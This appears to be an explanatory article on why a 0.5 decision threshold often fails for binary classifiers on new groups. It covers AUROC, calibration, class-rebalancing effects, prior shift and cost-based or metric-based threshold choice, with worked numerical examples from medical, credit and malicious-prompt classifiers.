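# Why a 0.5 decision threshold can fail on unseen groups, and how small labelled samples are used to recalibrate classifiers

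## What do a classifier's score, threshold and AUROC each measure?

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as chest X-rays that show a disease and those that do not, or prompts that attack a language model and harmless ones. Most classifiers do this in two steps. A model fitted to labelled examples gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier then flags every case that scores at or above a decision threshold. One step can fail while the other still works. At a new hospital, or on a new dataset, the scores may still rank the cases that should be flagged above most others, while the old threshold flags too many cases or too few.

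This happened with edema, or fluid in the lungs, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ran it on 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. It caught 42% of edema cases at the NIH but only about one of 121 at Stanford. Yet when a Stanford X-ray with edema was paired with one without it, the one with edema still scored higher in about 83% of pairs. A second network, of a different design, caught none of the 121 cases. The researchers had tuned a threshold for each finding on NIH data rather than using a default.

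### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, likens the score to the chance of rain and the decision to whether to take an umbrella. By default the library flags a case when its score exceeds 0.5, a cutoff that is right only under particular assumptions about the scores and about the cost of each kind of error.

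Statisticians often work with the log-odds of a score, its logit:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, a score of 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2, and a score of 0.1 has a logit of about −2.2. Logistic regression and most neural networks compute the logit first, then convert it to a score. The logit is convenient for describing shifts because it has no upper or lower limit. For example, adding 1 to every logit raises every score without pushing any past 1.

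Comparing a classifier's decisions with the true labels sorts the cases into four groups. Suppose a classifier flags 24 of 100 cases, and 20 of the 100 are actually positive (a prevalence of 20%).

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 true positives | 8 false positives | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The usual measures of decision quality all come from these four counts.

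| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of positives that the classifier flags | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of negatives that it leaves unflagged | 72/80 = 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 16/24 = 0.67 |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 88/100 = 0.88 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 32/(32 + 8 + 4) = 0.73 |
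| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 | 0.70 |

Each value is calculated at one threshold, and a threshold together with its error rates is called an operating point. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. If the classifier flagged all 100 cases, sensitivity would be 1, but precision would drop to 0.20, F1 to 0.33 and J to 0. Accuracy is a poor guide when positives are rare, because if the classifier flagged no cases, accuracy would still be 0.80 even though F1 and J would both be 0.

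Machine-learning papers report F1 most often for this kind of problem, but it has serious critics. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should, on average, reach its best value when the scores are the true probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or weigh the costs of errors properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both. Its formula leaves out true negatives, so the result depends on which class counts as positive. Swapping the positive and negative classes in the example raises F1 from 0.73 to 0.92 without changing any decisions.

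### Ranking: the ROC curve and AUROC

AUROC measures how well a classifier's scores separate positive from negative cases, without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold.

| Threshold set at the score of this case | True label | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
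|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Positive | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | Positive | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Negative | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.70 | Positive | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.60 | Negative | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.45 | Negative | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.40 | Positive | 4/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.30 | Negative | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.20 | Negative | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 0.10 | Negative | 4/4 | 6/6 |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above 0.95 and the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each positive moves the curve up by a quarter and each negative moves it right by a sixth. The area under the curve therefore consists of six strips, each a sixth wide, with heights of 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.83.

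Counting positive-negative pairs gives the same number. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. The positives at 0.95 and 0.85 outscore all six negatives, the one at 0.70 outscores five, and the one at 0.40 outscores three. That is 20 pairs out of 24, or 0.83. A tie would count as half. AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. An AUROC of 0.5 means the order is no better than chance, and 1 means every positive scores higher than every negative.

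A classifier in use has one threshold, so it operates at only one point on the ROC curve. At a threshold of 0.5, the example classifier flags five cases, three of them correctly. At 0.97 it would flag none, but its AUROC would still be 0.83. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC as a measure of ranking but add that no AUROC is high enough to call a model useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the popularity of rank-based measures to psychology, where researchers fixed the prevalence by design, and to information retrieval, where a user reads a fixed number of results however good they are. Neither use depends much on what a single score, such as 0.7, means.

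### Calibration: whether the scores match the frequencies

Calibration is about exactly that. A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s, the share of positives among the cases with that score is s:

P(positive | score = s) = s

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. This check requires a group of forecasts and can't be applied to a single one.

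A reliability diagram draws this kind of table as a graph. It sorts the cases into bins by score and plots the observed share of positives in each bin against the bin's mean score. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between observed share and mean score, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

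ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share of positives in bin − mean score in bin|

If the same ten cases are split into two bins at 0.5, the upper five have a mean score of 0.78 and 60% of them are positive, a gap of 0.18. The lower five have a mean score of 0.29 and 20% are positive, a gap of 0.09. The ECE here is the average of the two gaps, 0.135. With five bins of equal width, the same ten scores give an ECE of 0.235. ECE values are therefore hard to compare between papers that bin differently, especially with small samples.

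The name also covers two different quantities. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins and compared the score for the positive class with the share of positives, as above. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compares the classifier's confidence in the class it predicts with its accuracy, so a score of 0.1 counts as a negative prediction with a confidence of 0.9. The binary version is relevant to a threshold on the positive score.

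The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, so lower is better. (Brier's original definition sums over both classes, which doubles the value.) The ten cases have a Brier score of 0.182. Giving every case a score of 0.4, the prevalence, would yield 0.240. Silva Filho and colleagues show how the Brier score splits into a calibration loss, which a better map from scores to probabilities can remove, and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases of different classes.

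Ranking and calibration are separate properties, as two changes to the ten scores show. The first divides every score by ten, and the second replaces every score with 0.4. The ECE values use the same two bins as before.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Cases flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.833 | 0.135 | 0.182 | 5 |
| Divided by ten | 0.833 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0 |
| All set to 0.4 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |

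Dividing every score by the same positive number keeps the cases in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, but calibration can become much worse. A constant score equal to the proportion of positive cases has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but cannot tell cases apart.

Published classifiers show similar patterns even on test data from the same dataset as their training data. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a radiology model that, at a threshold of 0.5, never flagged 11 of its 14 findings in 12,000 test studies. One of those 11 had an AUROC of 0.830. The model's failure to flag that finding does not by itself prove that the scores were wrong, because the finding was present in only 2.7% of studies, and even well-calibrated scores for something so rare may seldom reach 0.5. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports the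 opposite error. Its logistic regression ranked all 61 test patients perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but flagged 14 of the 23 who did not have chronic kidney disease. Moving the threshold can fix much of this. One breast-imaging model in *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.940 but a macro F1 (the average of the F1 values for each class) of only 0.385 at a threshold of 0.5. With the same scores and a threshold chosen on validation data, its macro F1 was 0.867.

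### New groups, and how to test on them

The source is the data on which developers built a classifier and set its threshold. The target is the data on which someone then uses it. A target may be a new site, such as another hospital, or a new group, meaning any set of cases with something in common, such as an age band, a language or a type of scanner. Any difference between source and target is a distribution shift, and the literature distinguishes three standard kinds. The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues has an example of each:

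- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs: the X-ray beam passed from back to front in 62% of the NIH test images, but in only 16% of the Stanford images with a recorded view.
- Prior shift, or label shift, is a change in the prevalence: edema was present in 2% of the NIH test images and in 17% of the Stanford ones.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the same image may get a different label: the NIH labels come from text-mining of radiology reports, and the Stanford labels from a consensus of three or five radiologists.

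Pure prior shift does not change the inputs within each class. Sensitivity depends only on the scores of the positive cases, so prior shift alone could not have caused the missed edema.

Ordinary cross-validation hides such differences because it splits cases at random, so every group appears in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-group-out testing keeps each group together. With five groups, researchers train the classifier five times, each time on four groups, and test it on the remaining one. When the groups are whole datasets, this is called leave-one-dataset-out testing. The test is valid only if the left-out group also plays no part in choosing the threshold. *REDE* (2026), a study of gene-expression tests for three cancers, treats the locked threshold as part of the diagnostic rule. Several of its gene panels ranked tumour samples well in a new cohort but failed at that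 threshold.

*Beyond the Fold* (2026) applied the leave-one-dataset-out procedure to software that recognises action units, the standard codes for facial movements, and kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout. AUROC varied much less than F1 from one held-out dataset to the next. On the UNBC dataset, one action unit had an AUROC of 0.837 but an F1 of 0.419.

A gap like that does not by itself show that the threshold is at fault, since F1 also tends to fall when positives are rare. To isolate the threshold's effect, one compares its performance with that of the oracle threshold, the one that works best on the target test cases. The difference is called the threshold gap. The oracle threshold can't be known in advance, so its performance is only an upper bound. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a leave-one-dataset-out study of classifiers for malicious prompts, the oracle threshold ranged from 0.01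 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Compared with the oracle threshold, keeping 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA, a collection of prompt-injection attacks, by 8 points on a second dataset, and by less than one point on two others.

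## When is 0.5 the right threshold?

If a classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated, so that each score is the true probability that a case is positive, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors on average. A different threshold is usually better if one kind of error is worse than the other, or if the aim is a high F1 or Youden's J.

### Thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving it unflagged is p × C_FN. Flagging costs no more than the alternative when

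(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general rule in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. The threshold depends only on how much worse a false positive is than a true negative, and how much worse a false negative is than a true positive. It can vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount when it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud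 is at least 0.15, and a $1,000 payment when it is at least 0.04. Most of the $1,000 payments it refuses near the 0.04 threshold will be legitimate.

In medicine, the harm from errors is harder to state in dollars, but clinicians can say how many unnecessary interventions they would accept to catch one more case. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors decide how extensive surgery should be. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (19 to one) to 40% (three to two), all below 50%.

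These ratios apply to patients right at the threshold, and the average over all flagged patients is much better. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of 894 women, 414 with a malignant tumour and 164 with a benign one.

The cost rule gives the best decisions as long as each case's score is on the same side of the threshold as its true probability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that a classifier can support the best decisions at one threshold while its scores are wrong elsewhere. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right when the two kinds of error are equally bad and the scores meet this condition at 0.5.

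### Thresholds that maximise F1 or Youden's J

Many researchers choose a threshold by maximising a performance measure, without stating any costs. Different measures lead to different thresholds, even with the same calibrated scores. Take 1,000 cases with a prevalence of 10%, which a calibrated classifier sorts into six groups:

| Score | Cases | Positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 |
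| 0.40 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 180 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 650 | 13 |

The next table shows what happens as the threshold moves down through the groups. The last column counts each false positive as 1 and each false negative as 9.

| Lowest score flagged | Cases flagged | Errors | F1 | Youden's J | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 76 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 620 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 70 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 470 |
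| 0.40 | 110 | 78 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 350 |
| 0.20 | 170 | 114 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 350 | 276 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 380 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 900 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the top two groups and makes the fewest errors (70), but it misses half of the positives. Flagging three groups gives the highest F1, and flagging four gives the highest J and the lowest cost.

The F1 result follows a general rule, which Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved: with calibrated scores, the best threshold for F1 is half of the best attainable F1. A short argument shows why. F1 can be written as

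F1 = 2 × true positives / (cases flagged + positives)

If cases are flagged one at a time from the highest score down, each case with probability p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 as long as 2p is larger than the current F1, so the best place to stop is where p falls to F1 / 2. In the example, the best F1 is 0.63 and half of it is 0.31, which lies between the group at 0.40 and the group at 0.20. Lipton and colleagues prove the rule by comparing F1 with and without a thin slice of scores flagged. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule by setting a derivative to zero. It also finds that the best threshold for the product of precision and recall is half of the precision.

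When a classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect classifier. Worse classifiers have lower thresholds. If a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging every case maximises expected F1. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the 26,853 subject labels used for biomedical articles. If a classifier has lost the information it needs to predict a rare label, maximising F1 separately for each label attaches that label to a great many articles.

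The rule also makes the decision about one case depend on the other cases in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so a case is flagged only if its probability is above 1/3. A case with a probability of 0.1 would not be flagged in that batch, but it would be flagged in a batch where it had the highest probability, even though the case and the cost of an error are the same.

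The same one-case-at-a-time argument works for Youden's J. Flagging a case with probability p raises sensitivity by p divided by the number of positives, on average, and lowers specificity by 1 − p divided by the number of negatives. J rises if

p / (1 − p) > positives / negatives

which is true when p is greater than the prevalence. The best threshold for J on calibrated scores is therefore the prevalence itself, 0.1 in the example.

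Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that J treats both errors equally only at a prevalence of 50%, though people often describe it as always doing so. At 25%, maximising J counts one missed patient as three false alarms, and at 75% it counts one false alarm as three missed patients. Smits doubts that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. Smits thinks J does suit some tests, such as a screening test for a rare disease, which should have high sensitivity if a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. Another is a test for a common condition, which should have high specificity if a positive result leads to an invasive procedure.

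Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it has the same best threshold as J. By default, scikit-learn's tool for tuning thresholds maximises balanced accuracy. With calibrated scores, this default moves the threshold from 0.5 to near the prevalence, and users may not realise that the change implies a new cost ratio.

Problems also arise when researchers choose a threshold by weighing the harms of false positives and false negatives, then judge it by accuracy or F1. ADNEX had underestimated the risk of malignancy in the 894 women. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, sensitivity at the 10% threshold improved, but accuracy and F1 got worse. The journal version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the general point that unless the threshold is 0.5 or the prevalence, correct probabilities are not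 guaranteed to give the best expected value of any such measure.

### How training moves scores away from probabilities

We have assumed so far that the scores are true probabilities. Common training methods can produce scores that are not, even before the classifier is applied to a new group, and some do so by design.

When positives are rare, developers often give them more weight in training. scikit-learn's "balanced" setting gives each class a weight of total cases / (number of classes × cases in that class) (*question about class_weights in LogisticRegression*, scikit-learn mailing list, 2017). With 100 positives and 900 negatives, each positive gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 100) = 5 and each negative gets 1,000 / (2 × 900) ≈ 0.56, so a positive counts nine times as much as a negative.

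Logistic regression and most neural networks learn by minimising log loss, a penalty that is smallest on average when the scores equal the true probabilities. With weights w₁ for positives and w₀ for negatives, the score that minimises the penalty for cases with true probability p becomes

s = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

This multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by w₁ / w₀. A case with a true probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 9 makes them 1 to 1, so the classifier gives the case a score of 0.5. The weights add ln 9, or about 2.2, to every case's logit.

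| True probability | Score with balanced weights |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 |

The cases keep the same order, so AUROC is unchanged. But a threshold of 0.5 now flags 170 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example, up from 70. In effect, the developer has lowered the threshold to 0.1, the prevalence, which treats a missed positive as nine times as bad as a false positive.

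Resampling has much the same effect. Developers may duplicate positives (oversampling), discard negatives (undersampling) or create artificial positives by interpolating between real ones (a method called SMOTE). Elkan showed that multiplying the number of negatives by t / (1 − t) makes a score of 0.5 correspond to a true probability of t. For t = 0.1, this means keeping one negative in nine. However, Elkan recommended training on the original data and applying the cost rule to the resulting probabilities. Developers who rebalance may accidentally account for the costs twice. If a developer uses balanced weights at 10% prevalence and then also lowers the threshold to 0.1, the classifier will flag every case with a true probability above about 0.012.

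Experiments with logistic regression match the theory closely. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each. At a prevalence of 10%, scores from the rebalanced models were typically too high by at least 2.1 logits, compared with the formula's prediction of 2.2. At 1%, they were typically too high by at least 4.5, compared with a prediction of 4.6. Rebalancing did not systematically improve AUROC.

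They also trained models on real data from premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, about a fifth of whom had a malignant one. A standard logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 detected only 31% of malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing the training data brought sensitivity to around 70% and specificity to around 75%, but so did lowering the threshold to 0.192, the prevalence in the training set, without rebalancing. If a doctor read the rebalanced models' scores as probabilities and used a threshold of 0.3 or higher to decide whom to treat, the result would be worse than treating nobody, given the relative harms of unnecessary treatment and missed tumours that such a threshold implies.

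The undated tutorial *Imbalanced classification*, by the company Probabl, shows how a sound model can appear to fail at a threshold of 0.5. It simulates a million cases with a prevalence of 2.5% and fits a well-calibrated logistic regression, which flags almost nothing at that threshold. Undersampling raises recall from 0 to 0.50, with a precision of 0.06. The model's coefficients are still close to the true ones, and only the intercept, the constant added to every logit, is far off. Recalibrating the scores returns recall at 0.5 to almost zero.

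The distortion is less predictable with more flexible models. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. In one dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so full rebalancing should raise scores by about 3.2 logits. Scores from XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, were too high by 3.3 logits after oversampling and 3.4 after undersampling, but by only 1.8 after SMOTE. Some models' scores were also distorted in a way that adding or subtracting a constant can't correct. The calibration slope measures this distortion. It is 1 when the scores are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too close to 0 and 1. SMOTE lowered the slope on the diabetes data from 0.98 to 0.17 for AutoGluon, a system that builds and combines models automatically.

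Rebalancing slightly lowered AUROC, with a typical change between −0.002 and −0.01 across the ten datasets. The one clear exception was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. However, its Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118, so the probabilities became much worse even though the ranking improved. XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* recommends balancing the weights if only AUROC matters, but not rebalancing if the probabilities have to be right.

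Scores can also be too extreme without any rebalancing. Elkan describes this in naive Bayes, an older method that treats the inputs as independent within each class. Naive Bayes usually ranks cases well, but it counts overlapping evidence several times, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Large neural networks are often overconfident too, but not always. In the study by Andersen and colleagues, a neural network trained on the original data had a slope of 0.91, while the random forest for low blood sugar had a slope of 0.11.

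Overconfidence by itself may do no harm at a threshold of 0.5. If a network doubles every logit, a logit of 0 stays at 0, so the same cases score above 0.5 as before. At other thresholds, doubling the logits changes which cases score above the threshold. For example, a true probability of 0.25 has a logit of −1.1, which doubles to −2.2 and gives a score of 0.1. A hospital that set its threshold at 0.1 because it considers a missed case worse than a false alarm would then miss every patient with a true risk between 10% and 25%.

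### Why 0.5 persists

One reason 0.5 is widely used is that scikit-learn's standard command for predicting a class has it built in as the default, so users who want another threshold have to wrap the classifier in a second tool. The manual describes the default as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives the example of an insurance company whose best threshold was around 0.02.

Another reason is that, with two classes, flagging a case when its probability is above 0.5 means choosing the more likely class. This gives the highest accuracy if the scores are calibrated. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy and so have this threshold built in.

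A threshold of 0.5 also has methodological advantages. It needs no labelled cases from the new group, and if every study uses it, researchers can't improve their results by tuning the threshold to the test set. Tuning also risks overfitting, and the scikit-learn documentation says never to choose a threshold on the data used to train the classifier.

This is an argument for fixing the threshold in advance, though, and not for 0.5 in particular. A threshold of 0.1, chosen before anyone has seen the test data because a missed positive is judged nine times as bad as a false positive, also needs no labels and is just as hard to manipulate. Developers can also still influence the decisions when the threshold stays at 0.5, since their choice of class weights can move the effective threshold to 0.1 without changing the number in the code. Any fixed threshold also relies on a score meaning the same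 thing in the new group as in the old one.

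## How can AUROC stay high while F1 and precision fall?

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Precision and F1 also depend on where the threshold falls among the scores and on how common positives are. In a new group, either can change while the ranking stays the same.

### Why AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores

AUROC stays exactly the same if every score s is replaced with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, meaning g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. AUROC depends only on whether each positive scores higher than, lower than or the same as each negative, and g preserves all of these comparisons.

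The whole ROC curve stays the same too. The cases with s ≥ t are also the cases with g(s) ≥ g(t), so a threshold of g(t) on the new scores flags exactly the cases that t flagged on the old ones. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) proves the same for the precision-recall curve, so a change of scale doesn't affect the area under that curve either.

If the threshold stays at 0.5 when the scores change, however, the classifier flags the cases with g(s) ≥ 0.5, which are those whose old score was at least g⁻¹(0.5). Squaring every score, for example, has the same effect on decisions as raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.71.

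The function has to be strictly increasing. If it is flat anywhere, cases with different scores become tied, and AUROC can change. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives an example from credit risk. An analyst multiplies every default probability by the same number to match a higher default rate, then caps the results at 1, so all the borrowers at the cap end up with the same score.

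Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) warn in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that a model can have a good AUROC on both validation and test data even if its scores shift a lot between them. For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUROC as a measure of "potential" predictive ability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* similarly describes it as the expected performance of an ideally calibrated version of the scores, which may differ from the model's actual scores.

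### Precision and prevalence

A simple model can be used to calculate the size of these effects. Suppose half of the cases are positive. The logits of positive cases follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and those of negative cases follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and the same standard deviation. At a logit of z, the density of positives is e^z times the density of negatives, so the odds that the case is positive are e^z. The score implies the same odds, so the classifier is calibrated.

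A random positive's logit minus a random negative's logit has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.83. This difference is above zero with probability 0.92, which is the AUROC. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, which is one standard deviation below the positives' mean and one above the negatives' mean. Sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1 are therefore all 0.84.

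Precision depends on sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence π:

precision = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The top line is the share of all cases that are true positives, and the bottom line adds the share that are false positives. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) × π / (1 − π)

In the example, sensitivity divided by the false positive rate is 0.84 / 0.16, or about 5.3. At a prevalence of 50%, the classifier produces 5.3 true positives for each false positive. At 10%, there are nine negatives for every positive, so the ratio drops to 5.3 / 9 = 0.59, which gives a precision of 0.37.

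| Prevalence | AUROC | Precision at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 | Score at which the best F1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Every row has the same scores within each class and the same sensitivity and specificity at 0.5. When prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, F1 drops by 0.33, and the best possible threshold recovers only 0.10 of that. The other 0.23 is due to the much larger share of negatives. Accuracy at 0.5 doesn't reflect the change at all. It stays at 0.84, although flagging nobody would now give 0.90.

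Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, propose a way to take prevalence out of the comparison. They weight the false positives to give the precision the classifier would have had at a reference prevalence π₀:

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + FP × π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)))

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. In the example, with π = 0.1 and π₀ = 0.5, each false positive is weighted by one ninth, and precision rises from 0.37 back to 0.84. If the adjusted precision in a new group is well below the source precision, something other than prevalence has changed.

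### Prior shift in log-odds

A change in prevalence also makes calibrated scores wrong, by an amount that follows from Bayes' rule. For a case with inputs x,

odds(positive | x) = P(x | positive) / P(x | negative) × π / (1 − π)

Under prior shift, the first factor is the same in source and target. Dividing the target odds by the source odds cancels it and leaves only the ratio of the prevalence odds. In logarithms:

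target logit = source logit + logit(target prevalence) − logit(source prevalence)

Every case needs the same correction to its log-odds. If prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, that correction is −ln 9, or about −2.2. An old score of 0.50 now corresponds to a probability of 0.10, and an old score of 0.90 to a probability of 0.50. Flagging cases with old scores of 0.90 or higher therefore gives the fewest errors, about 70 per 1,000 cases, compared with 159 at the old threshold. The threshold that maximises F1 is an old score of 0.80, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.31, half of the best F1.

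Tasche notes that the logistic regression form of this correction dates back to at least 1979 and that credit-risk analysts often use it. Tasche also notes that prior shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so if the true AUROC differs between source and target, prior shift can't be the only cause. But an equal AUROC doesn't prove that only prevalence has changed, because any strictly increasing change in the scores also preserves AUROC.

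In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, adding about 2.3 to every logit would correct for the higher prevalence of edema at Stanford, but the difference in prevalence alone can't explain the cases that the network missed.

Prevalence can change for many reasons. A smaller share of people are sick in a screening programme than in a specialist clinic, and developers often add positives to their data. Siblini and colleagues note that in some applications, such as fraud detection, prevalence can vary tenfold from one day to the next.

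### Scores that shift, stretch or bend

The next table applies different changes to the same example. Prevalence is 50% except in the second row.

| Change | AUROC | Recall at 0.5 | Precision at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 | Recall at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Prevalence falls to 10% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Every logit drops by 3 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
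| Every logit halves | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Every score is squared | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Class means move to +1 and −1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

If a constant shift lowers every logit by 3, the mean logit of the positives falls to −1, and the classifier misses the 69% of positives that are now below the threshold. Almost every case it still flags is positive. Lowering the threshold to a logit of −3, which is a score of 0.047, restores every original decision and brings F1 back to 0.84.

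A shift in the other direction lowers F1 less in this example. If every logit rises by 3, recall is 0.99, precision is 0.59 and F1 is 0.74. F1 stays this high partly because half of the cases are positive, so flagging every case would already give an F1 of 0.67. At a prevalence of 10%, the same upward shift would reduce precision to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24.

Changes in equipment can move scores in this way. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulates a software update that makes a scanner's images sharper. The update suddenly and substantially changed the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and automatically realigning the model's outputs restored it. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, separate thresholds for three devices cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

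Groups of people can differ in the same way. Older people and people with less schooling tend to score lower on tests for cognitive impairment, even if they are not impaired. Scorers of one such test, the MoCA, sometimes add a point for anyone with 12 years of education or less (González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni, 2026, *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores*). This attempts to cancel a constant shift between groups.

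A change in labelling rules can have a similar effect even if the scores stay the same. If doctors at the new site count milder cases as positive, half of the cases with a score of 0.3 may now be positive. The old threshold is then too high, although the scores may still rank the cases well.

Halving or doubling every logit changes the spread of the scores but doesn't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, halving reduces recall from 0.46 to 0.12, because only cases that originally scored at least 0.988 are still flagged. Doubling raises recall to 0.67, because every case that originally scored at least 0.75 is now flagged, but it also raises the false positive rate from 1.8% to 6.1%.

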